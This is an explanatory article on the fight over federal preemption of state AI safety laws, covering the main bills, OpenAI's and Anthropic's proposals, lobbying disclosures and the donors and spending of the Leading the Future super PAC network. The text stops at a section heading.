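# Lobbying and political money in the fight over preempting state AI laws

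## State AI laws, federal preemption and the legal channels for influence

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In American AI policy, the term refers to the dispute over whether Congress should override state laws regulating artificial intelligence, especially those of California and New York. Congress has not enacted a general AI statute. Since 2025, AI companies, their investors and their critics have spent heavily to influence whether those state laws survive. Supporters of preemption warn of a "patchwork", the industry's word for AI laws that differ from state to state. Opponents answer that states have acted where Congress has not, and that an override would replace working safeguards with weak ones or none.

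Between May 2025 and June 2026, Republicans in Congress, the White House and finally a bipartisan pair of House members made five attempts to preempt state AI laws. As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides those laws.

### Why preemption takes an act of Congress

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, courts apply a valid federal statute over a state statute that conflicts with it. Congress can say in a statute that it overrides state law, which is called express preemption, and the main AI proposals have taken this approach. Courts can also infer preemption where a company could not obey both laws at once, where the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one, or where federal rules cover a field so completely that they leave no room for state law. All of these forms of preemption require a federal law. A federal agency can sometimes preempt state law by regulation, but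 only with authority from Congress.

An executive order directs only the federal executive branch, so it cannot by itself invalidate a state law. The president can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, or tell agencies to attach conditions to grants where Congress has left them discretion. The state law stays in force until a judge strikes it down under the Constitution or an existing statute, for example because it unduly burdens interstate commerce.

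Preemption also varies in how much it restricts states. A federal law may set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which prevents them from doing so. A moratorium bars states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed period, with or without federal rules to replace those laws.

### The state laws at stake

Four state measures on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have drawn most of the attention. The first, California's SB 1047, would have required developers of very expensive models to adopt safety protocols and keep the ability to shut a model down, and would have made them liable if a model caused mass harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were.

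A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a milder successor that took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it bars retaliation against employees who raise concerns. Illinois went further with SB 315. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), identified it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

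New York's RAISE Act has two versions, and judging influence on it requires comparing them. The first, which the legislature passed in June 2025, barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislators agreed to rewrite it along the lines of SB 53. The rewritten act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, drops the bar on release. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it applies to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, requires incident reports within 72 hours and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. Repeat violations cost up to $3 million. The maximum penalties for first and repeat violations therefore each fell by a factor of ten. People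 often compare the old $30 million with the new $1 million, which overstates the reduction because the first figure is for repeat violations and the second is for a first violation.

Hochul directly pressed for the changes after technology companies had lobbied for months for a weaker bill. The lobbying may have swayed her, she may have wanted New York's law to match California's, or both.

The outcome in New York fits a wider pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills through June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding proposals made little progress, while modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law. The three surviving statutes therefore overlap a good deal. For frontier developers, the patchwork consists mostly of different reporting deadlines and one state's audit requirement.

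### Five federal attempts

The first and bluntest attempt at preemption came in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state laws regulating AI models and automated decision systems, with no federal rules to replace them. Supporters chose a budget bill because it can pass the Senate by simple majority, while ordinary legislation usually needs 60 votes. To satisfy the Senate's budget rules, supporters there recast the ban as a condition on federal broadband money, and a late compromise would have cut it to five years. The compromise collapsed, and on July 1, 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. That vote overstates opposition to preemption itself, since many Republicans who voted to remove this version later supported others.

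*GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported in November that Republican lawmakers were again looking for a way to block enforcement of state AI laws, within months of their previous attempt. This time they turned to the annual defense bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so it attracts provisions that could not pass alone. The party's leaders left the provision out in December, according to the headline of *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*.

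President Trump then acted without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with those laws. The order asked White House officials to draft a legislative proposal, which implied that the president could not preempt state laws alone. It did not repeal any state law, and SB 53 took effect on schedule about three weeks later.

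The White House released its legislative proposal, a national AI framework, in March 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*, it called on Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" and replace them with a minimally burdensome national standard. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning power over data centers, and control of their own governments' use of AI. They could no longer regulate AI development, which the White House called "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. The framework had no legal force, but the next attempt kept its distinction between developing a model and using one.

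The first preemption attempt with a Democrat's name on it was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft released on June 4, 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner before Trahan agreed, according to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. Trahan cited the hacking abilities of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, as her reason.

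The draft's preemption clause covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models and would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). State laws on the use or deployment of AI would have survived, as would common-law claims such as product liability and general statutes on civil rights, copyright and privacy. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as laws that the draft would "federalize". It separately lists laws that the draft would "preempt", including California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data, and part of SB 942, on watermarks for AI-generated content. Roll Call noted that the bill's text does not separate the two categories, and the effect would be the same for a state that wanted to enforce its own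 frontier law.

In return the draft offered real obligations. According to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and comply with it;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives were in imminent danger;
- hire an auditor, licensed by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to check their compliance and judge whether their safeguards were adequate.

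Fines could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the federal rules. On paper, the audits and daily fines go further than New York's law, but the ordinary deadline for reporting incidents is 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York. This form of preemption differs greatly from the 2025 moratorium, which would have set no federal rules in place of the state laws.

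Safety advocates objected that the draft would restrict what states could do next. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn the current floor on state legislation into "a federal ceiling" and called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the focus on catastrophic risk but did not think this justified overriding the states. Some groups also argued that the clause would reach further than its wording suggested. For example, a state law requiring chatbots to refuse certain requests regulates use on its face, but a developer might have to retrain the model to comply. Industry did not unite behind the draft either. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action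 and listed business groups among its opponents, alongside labor and civil society.

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced a narrower successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists it as H.R. 9925. The sponsors' announcement, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, used the industry's vocabulary when it promised a uniform standard "to prevent a patchwork of state regulations".

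The new preemption clause is narrower than the old one but would last longer, because it has no expiry date. Section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle that risk, and the reporting of safety incidents. A law such as AB 2013, which concerns training data, would probably survive, but these three subjects are the core of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. Section 9 forbids states to adopt or enforce any law imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in these areas. The word "new" leaves some room to argue that existing statutes are safe, but the sponsors appear to disagree. A forum post on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, reports that their summary names all three state laws as displaced. The post also points out that the bill no longer contains the whistleblower protections in the June draft, which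 would matter less if states could still supply their own.

The federal requirements offered in exchange for preemption also expanded. The largest developers would face an outside assessment at least every six months, and the Secretary of Commerce could order a company to suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. Companies that defied such an order would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. Whether these requirements justify permanent preemption depends on whether the federal government would enforce them. The sponsors partly address this concern by letting state attorneys general sue under the audit provisions, though a federal suit over the same violation would put the state suit on hold.

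### Congress in December 2026

The bill did not become law before the midterm elections. In September, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards, CBS News reported in *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Democrats won both chambers on November 3. At least seven Republican Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts changed hands, according to an Associated Press count cited in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026).

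Republicans keep their majorities until the new Congress convenes in January. Trahan has continued to revise the FRONTIER Act during this lame-duck period, and on November 19 released a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends lapses and must be reintroduced.

The Republican-controlled Congress declined to pass restrictions, but Democrats plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centers when they take control in January, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). The bills will need either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto. Before the election, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch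 as Democrats take Congress*). Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees the veto threat as an opening for a light-touch law. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to outlast the midterms but think a federal standard is possible.

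Preemption is therefore likely to return as part of a deal. The White House wants it, many Democrats want binding safety rules, and neither side can easily legislate alone. Companies and advocacy groups now have reason to spend money to influence both whether a deal happens and what its terms are.

### Four channels for money and argument

Interested parties can reach lawmakers and officials through four main legal channels. Companies can spend without limit on any of them, but outsiders can later learn much more about what happened in some channels than in others.

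Public comments are written submissions to a government body that has asked for views, such as the one OpenAI sent the White House in March 2025. Anyone may file one and spend any amount preparing it. Agencies usually publish the text, but filers generally do not have to disclose what it cost or who paid for the research behind it. An op-ed, such as the one Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in June 2025, is also public and requires no filing.

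In registered lobbying, paid lobbyists directly contact lawmakers, their staff or senior officials. Organizations that spend more than a modest threshold on lobbying must file a quarterly report with Congress. The report lists the total spent, the issues and bills raised, the lobbyists' names and the chambers or agencies they contacted, but not the positions they took. Companies on opposite sides of the FRONTIER Act could therefore file nearly identical reports.

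A 501(c)(4) nonprofit is a tax-exempt advocacy group, named after a section of the tax code. It may lobby without limit and may spend on elections as long as electoral politics is not its primary activity. It must file an annual tax return showing its finances and report election spending that openly supports or opposes a federal candidate. It generally does not have to name its donors, which is why critics call such spending dark money.

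A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It mainly makes independent expenditures, which are uncoordinated spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate. It must report its spending to the Federal Election Commission and name everyone who gives more than $200 in a year. If a donor is a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, however, the report may show only the nonprofit's name, not the names of its funders. Both networks fighting over preemption combine super PAC and nonprofit money. Leading the Future is a super PAC with an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, while Public First is built around a 501(c)(4), Public First Action, with affiliated super PACs.

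## Judging a request for preemption: OpenAI's 2025 submission and Dario Amodei's op-ed

Companies write public comments and op-eds to persuade, but these are also the channels in which they set out terms. Five questions help a reader find the terms:

1. Which state laws would go?
2. What federal rules, if any, would replace them?
3. How long would the override last?
4. What would the companies give in return?
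5. Who would have to enact it?

The exact wording of a preemption statute determines which state laws it would override. Courts have developed ways of reading the phrases that recur in these statutes, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. But the White House framework of March 2026 relied on "undue burden", which has no established meaning in preemption law. A company that asks for relief from "burdensome" state laws has not specified which laws it wants preempted.

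The federal rule that would replace state laws matters just as much. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that when Congress has preempted state laws, it has typically put a substantive federal rule in their place. The Supreme Court has also held that Congress may not simply forbid states to legislate in a field, but has to create a federal scheme that regulates private conduct there. A request for preemption with no federal rule attached is therefore unusual and open to legal challenge. Preemption can still reach too far when the federal rule is good. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the June 2026 discussion draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but still judged it net-negative because it preempted so much.

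If an override of state laws expires after three years, its supporters must persuade Congress to renew it, whereas critics of a permanent override must persuade Congress to repeal it. A company's offer to accept a duty that a regulator can enforce is worth more than a promise to cooperate. Some requests for preemption go to officials who have no power to grant them.

### OpenAI's submission to the White House

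In early 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for views on a national AI Action Plan. OpenAI replied on March 13 with five sets of proposals. Chris Lehane (2025), then its vice president of global affairs, put preemption first. Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 less than six months earlier, and no state yet had a safety law in force for frontier developers.

Lehane proposed that AI companies work with the federal government on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", through a single "front door" overseen by the Commerce Department. Officials would learn about the companies' most advanced models and could test them on secure federal premises. In return, the companies would get classified intelligence on threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection for any information they shared. They would also get liability protections, including preemption of state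 rules on "frontier model security". According to a report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), Lehane said in an interview that the main point of contact could be the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's model-testing body.

The submission's most quoted number greatly overstates how many bills its request covered. Lehane wrote of relief from "781 and counting" state AI bills, a count that included AI-related bills of every kind. The preemption clause covered only frontier model security, and Lehane did not estimate how many of the 781 bills dealt with that. Some supporters still took the number at face value. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), a commentary sympathetic to the request, suggested that preemption could eliminate the bills "instantly".

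Lehane's only example of a rule to preempt was SB 1047, which was not law. OpenAI was mainly seeking protection from laws that states might pass later.

OpenAI proposed no national framework, so nothing binding would have replaced the state laws. Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told The Verge in March 2025 that the proposal "confuses me a little bit" for that reason. Ball's own newsletter, Hyperdimensional, has warned about state overregulation almost since it began, and he later published his own preemption plan there, *Be It Enacted*.

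Ball's objection holds up, even though the partnership would let officials test frontier models, which no state law then required. A company could leave whenever the tests became inconvenient, and it would lose only the benefits it had received for joining. It is also unclear whether a purely voluntary program would count as the kind of federal scheme that the Supreme Court requires.

Lehane gave no end date for the override. He conceded in a footnote that preemption "will require an act of Congress", so the White House could endorse the request but not grant it. Later in 2025, as the Trump administration prepared its executive order on state AI laws, a commentary in the National Law Review predicted that OpenAI and similar companies would argue that the order was enough to preempt those laws. It pointed out that OpenAI had already told the government the opposite.

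### The patchwork and China arguments

Lehane justified the request by arguing that a patchwork of state rules risked "bogging down innovation". He also argued that state laws help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

The patchwork argument depends on whether the state laws that pass impose incompatible requirements on frontier developers, and so far they mostly do not. A count of bills is not enough to show a conflict, because legislators introduce far more bills than they pass, and bills on deepfakes do not conflict with bills on model testing. CSIS found the same four measures for frontier developers recurring across state bills and international rules. OpenAI had reason to worry in March 2025, when nobody knew that the state laws would converge and SB 1047 had lacked only the governor's signature to become law. By June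 2026, though, the company itself was describing the laws of California, New York and Illinois as "harmonized".

Lehane also did not estimate the cost of compliance. He wrote that state laws "could impose" burdensome requirements that "may hinder" competitiveness. He said that preemption would help "AI companies of all sizes", but SB 1047, the one law he named, was aimed at developers of very expensive models and posed little threat to most startups.

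The China argument would count against nearly all domestic regulation, not only state laws. A state attorney general does have little power over a Chinese lab with no American offices, especially if anyone can download its model for free, as with DeepSeek's R1, Lehane's main example. But a federal regulator would have much the same difficulty, so weak enforcement abroad is as much a reason to drop a federal safety rule as a state one.

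The two arguments therefore support different remedies. A single binding federal standard would end the patchwork but would still burden American companies more than Chinese ones. Having no rules would address both complaints but leave the public unprotected. OpenAI's plan came closer to having no rules, and it would not have fully ended the patchwork, because companies that stayed out of the partnership would still have had to follow state law.

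In its submission to the same office, Google also called for federal preemption of state laws on frontier models. But it asked for a unified national framework too, and so at least acknowledged that something has to replace those laws.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has made a different argument, aimed at the courts rather than Congress, that some state AI laws already violate the Constitution because they burden interstate commerce. The Institute for Law & AI finds the claim hard to support. The leading case, *Pike*, concerned an Arizona rule that cantaloupes grown in the state had to be packed there, and the state's only interest was in protecting its growers. Laws such as the RAISE Act are safety legislation, an area where the Supreme Court has long accepted local regulation, and the Court noted in *Pike* that it was not dealing with legislation of that kind.

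### Amodei's op-ed

Amodei's op-ed appeared in the *New York Times* on June 5, 2025, while the Senate was considering the ten-year moratorium. He called the moratorium "too blunt" (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, 2025), mainly because AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast" (Fortune, 2025). He thought AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off". If he was right, senators in 2025 could not know which powers states would need in 2035.

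Amodei wanted the White House and Congress to create a national transparency standard instead of the moratorium. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*, AI developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models and explain how they planned to reduce risks. They would also have to disclose what they had done after testing to make sure their models were safe. Amodei argued that this information would help Congress decide whether to go further.

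Amodei suggested that, until there was a national standard, states should pass laws "narrowly focused on transparency and not overly prescriptive or burdensome", and he accepted that it could then supersede them. He and OpenAI therefore both accepted that federal law could displace state law on frontier models, but they disagreed about what had to happen first.

| Question | OpenAI, March 2025 | Amodei, June 2025 |
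|---|---|---|
| Which state laws would go? | Rules on frontier model security, for companies that join the partnership | State transparency laws, once a national standard exists |
| What would replace them? | A voluntary partnership | A mandatory transparency standard |
| For how long? | No end date | No end date |
| What would companies give? | Access and information, if they choose | Public testing policies, plans to reduce risk and an account of steps taken after tests |
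| Who would enact it? | Congress, according to a footnote | Congress, working with the White House |

The main difference between the two proposals is that companies could not opt out of Amodei's, which makes his stronger on that point. It would still have required little of the leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already published safety policies of this kind, and a developer with a weak policy could comply by publishing it.

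The offer to supersede state laws was also risky. That same month, New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act, the one that barred unsafe releases. Replacing a law like that with a federal disclosure rule would have weakened safety regulation.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics almost immediately accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a regulated company shapes the rules to serve its own interest. The libertarian magazine Reason responded to the op-ed with *This AI Company Wants Washington To Keep Its Competitors Off the Market*, which argued that people should be skeptical whenever the head of an established company calls for more regulation, and that Amodei's plan would leave Anthropic with less competition. The following year, the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* similarly warned that tighter rules would entrench the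 company.

Anthropic's most prominent accuser was David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, who said in October 2025 that the company was pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and driving state regulation that hurt startups. Amodei replied that Anthropic sells to startups and has no interest in harming them. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main requirements. He has also denied that the company's safety work is "safety theater", according to Fortune.

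Amodei has the stronger argument on startups. The rules Anthropic (2026) later proposed in its Advanced AI Framework would also exempt almost all startups. The rules would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing, and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

The charge is stronger where large competitors are concerned. Mandatory testing costs least for a company that already does it, so Anthropic would gain an advantage over any big rival with a thin safety program, and over a newcomer that grew past the thresholds and had to build a program quickly. But OpenAI's 2025 submission fits the definition of capture at least as well, since OpenAI sought relief from state liability in exchange for cooperation that companies could withdraw. Both companies had an interest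 in what they proposed, which is a good reason to read the terms closely but does not settle whether they are good.

### What lobbying reports add

Both companies have reported spending more and more on federal lobbying. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, each a company record, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Both broke their records in the second quarter. Anthropic's spending rose to $1.97 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and OpenAI's rose to $1.2 million. Over the six months, Anthropic spent about $3.6 million and OpenAI $2.2 million.

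Meta spends far more. It reported $8 million in the first quarter of 2025 and $5.8 million in the second, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025). It spent another $5.8 million in the third, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), for a nine-month total of $19.6 million. In 2026 it spent $5.99 million in the second quarter and, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), $5.9 million in the third. Andreessen Horowitz also lobbies, but its founders are best known in this fight for funding Leading the Future.

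Bloomberg Government calculated in *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work across all clients in 2025.

Lobbying totals sometimes differ between sources. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the news division of a government watchdog, put the combined spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 23 percent from the second. That implies about $6.1 million in the second quarter, of which Nvidia would have spent about $2.9 million. The Next Web reported that Anthropic spent $1.97 million that quarter, more than Nvidia. The two outlets may treat the fees of outside lobbying firms differently. Comparisons between companies or quarters are more reliable when all the figures come from one source.

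Even an accurate total would not show how much a company spent on preemption, because companies do not have to break down their lobbying spending by issue. Meta's lobbying in the spring of 2025 covered misinformation, radio spectrum, trade and children's online safety as well as AI. In the second quarter of 2026, OpenAI lobbied on copyright, cloud computing and cybersecurity, among other issues, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic had its own urgent reason to lobby that quarter, because the Commerce Department had imposed export controls that forced the company to take models offline.

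Because the reports omit positions, readers can also easily misjudge which side the money is on. Anthropic outspent OpenAI in both of the first two quarters of 2026, and by June it was asking for stricter federal rules than OpenAI was. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was wrong about at least one large spender when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Federal reports also leave out lobbying in state capitals, where OpenAI did more and more of its work in 2026.

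### How the two companies' positions changed

OpenAI at first kept to its original offer. On October 27, 2025, in a second submission to the same White House office, Lehane (2025) again proposed preemption for companies that chose to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. He now conceded that states could be useful "laboratories for democracy" on subjects such as child safety and AI education.

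The larger change came in 2026, after the push for a federal law had stalled. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* described OpenAI's backup plan, which Lehane called "reverse federalism", to lobby for similar laws in one state after another until they added up to a national standard. The company's endorsement of Illinois's approach, including mandatory outside audits, pleasantly surprised even Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode.

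On June 2, 2026, OpenAI turned the plan into a federal proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which treated SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the foundation for a federal law with mandatory audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks once that law was in place. OpenAI had asked for liability protections in 2025 but now opposed "blanket safe harbors". The proposal largely answers Ball's objection, because it would replace the state laws with binding federal rules.

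But the new rules had gaps. CAISI would eventually have to evaluate the most capable models before release, but it could not block them, and a developer could release a model without penalty if CAISI missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI for specifying preemption in far more detail than the methods, thresholds and assessors the safeguards would depend on. If Congress followed that blueprint, states could lose their powers before the federal system worked.

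OpenAI's support for state laws also had limits. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) urged states to pass laws that mirrored one another, warned against "policy creep" and argued that states should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts. He called the Obernolte-Trahan draft "a productive step forward". Forkast reported that by about September, OpenAI had endorsed new AI requirements in California and was calling on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules. The company accepted much more regulation than it had in March 2025, but it still wanted a single set of rules for frontier models.

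Anthropic later set stricter conditions for preemption. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that transparency had been the right approach while the risks were still unclear. He now thought the risks were clear, citing the ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview model to find security flaws. He wanted a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block or reverse the release of dangerous models.

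The company changed its terms for preemption to match. Anthropic wrote in its framework that Congress should not preempt state law unless it enacts a federal regime that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" proposed there. Even then, it wrote, preemption should cover only the specific functions Congress takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favor of the states. Complying with the federal rules should not shield a company from liability under state law. Anthropic's summary, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says preemption should be "surgical".

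A transparency standard like the one Amodei proposed in 2025 would no longer meet these conditions. OpenAI's blueprint would not meet them either, because it would give the government no power to stop a release.

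## Tracing the money: Leading the Future, Public First and their donors

Election spending leaves a fuller record than lobbying does, and the Federal Election Commission (FEC) puts super PACs' reports online.

A reader can trace a network by starting with the donor list of its lead committee, which usually collects the largest gifts. The reader can then follow that committee's transfers to affiliated committees, and look up those committees' independent expenditures and the companies they paid. It helps to note where the names stop, because a nonprofit's donors and an obscure company's subcontractors may never appear.

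### Leading the Future's leaders and donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with an announced $100 million. Its leaders are Zac Moffatt, who runs the Republican digital firm Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto, a former aide to the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo. *OpenAI’s president and Andreessen Horowitz* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the group promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" and the politicians who support them. In April 2026 its leaders said they would judge candidates by their commitment to "a national regulatory framework on AI", according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. That phrase doesn't specify what the federal rules would require. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had both supported the 2025 moratorium, which included no federal rules.

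The network copies Fairshake, a group of cryptocurrency super PACs that spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis for the Intercept, describes the method as building a very large fund, using it to punish candidates who favor unwelcome regulation, and supporting allies in both parties. The two groups also share people and donors. Vlasto has been a Fairshake spokesman since 2023, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its largest donors. The investor Ron Conway broke with Fairshake in 2024 over its $12 million in ads for a Republican Senate candidate, but a year later was helping to fund Leading the Future, according to *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025).

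The lead committee's first filing, Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), covers August 15 to December 31, 2025. It lists $50.3 million in receipts, all but about $310,000 of it from two sources. A16Z Capital Management, an Andreessen Horowitz company, gave $25 million in August. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each in September.

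This filing lists the company's $25 million twice, once under the company's name and again as $12.5 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, because it attributes the partnership's gift to the two partners. Adding up every line gives $75.1 million in contributions, which is $25 million too much.

In February 2026 Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $12.5 million each, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, an online tracker of the network's money. That brought each man's total to $25 million, and the Brockmans have given $25 million together. These four people supplied $75 million of the lead committee's $75.1 million in contributions. The other $100,000 came from Perplex AI. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* describes Perplex AI as technically separate from the AI search company Perplexity, which, as a government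 contractor, is barred from spending on federal elections.

### Where Leading the Future sends its money

Leading the Future's lead committee had made no independent expenditures as of June 2026, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). It passes money to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each received $5 million in December 2025, $5 million in February 2026 and $10 million in the second quarter of 2026.

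Separate arms let the same donors appeal to each party's voters in those voters' own terms. In *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, written for the investigative outlet Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analyzed more than 300 online video ad campaigns. In Utah, a Think Big ad said the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA". In Texas, another ad promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Neither phrase indicated that the fight was over AI regulation.

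A third super PAC, Building the Future, supports candidates who favor data centers and began running ads only in mid-October 2026. Transformer reports that it spent $2.5 million, all to support Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Its latest available fundraising total, as of September 30, was zero. Near an election, super PACs must report large expenditures within a day or two but can disclose their donors later, so a committee that starts late can therefore spend millions before voters can see who funded it. Citation Needed attributes Building the Future's money to the same core backers as the rest of the network.

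The lead committee has also sent money outside the federal campaign finance system. In the first quarter of 2026, it gave $3 million to American Mission Florida, a state-level committee. In October 2025, it gave $500,000 to Build American AI, the network's nonprofit, which runs issue campaigns. Transformer considers it almost certain that Build American AI has other donors, but their names are not public.

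### Reconciling the totals

News stories give very different figures for the size of Leading the Future, partly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $100 million | The network's announced funding in August 2025 |
| $50.1 million | Contributions the lead committee had received by the end of 2025 |
| Over $140 million | The network's own total for all its groups, announced by April 2026 |
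| $80.8 million | Citation Needed's total for the network's super PACs |
| About $75.9 million | The same total without an apparent double count |
| $37.6 million | Independent expenditures in 50 races |

The launch figure must have been mostly pledges, since only half had reached the lead committee four months later. The April figure is about $65 million higher than the super PACs' filings show. It may have included a second $25 million from the Brockmans, which the group had said would arrive in the first quarter but never did. The rest of the difference could be other pledges or gifts to Build American AI, and no public filing separates the two. Moore reported in September 2026 that a dark money group backed by Andreessen and Brockman claimed to have $50 million for campaigns supporting data centers. Such money would not appear in the super PACs' totals.

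Even the $80.8 million appears to be too high. It includes $5.5 million for Think Big. Transformer's *Think Big* (2026) shows that this committee had raised $25 million by mid-October, $24.5 million from Leading the Future and $500,000 from Conway. Apart from Conway's $500,000, the Think Big money in Citation Needed's figure is therefore almost certainly a transfer from Leading the Future, which the tracker had already counted when the original donors gave it.

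The $37.6 million includes spending on candidates but not consultants, polling, transfers to state groups or money still in the bank. Half of the candidate spending supported Republicans and 28 percent supported Democrats. All of the network's negative spending, $8.2 million, targeted one Democrat, Alex Bores.

Sources also disagree about how much cash remains. Citation Needed's tracker shows $0, which cannot be right for mid-October, when Think Big alone reported $1.9 million. The tracker also shows $0 for Public First, so the data are probably missing. The lead committee had $31.5 million at the end of June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Shortly before the election, the Intercept counted $34 million across the network, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Press reports of just over $20 million may describe a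 later date or a single committee.

The next round of filings should settle the question. Post-election reports cover October 15 to November 23, and other committees have begun to file them. MAGA Inc.'s *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) is dated December 3. The equivalent reports for Leading the Future's committees will be the best source for its balance, which is the sum of their cash, not their receipts.

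### The two Delaware companies

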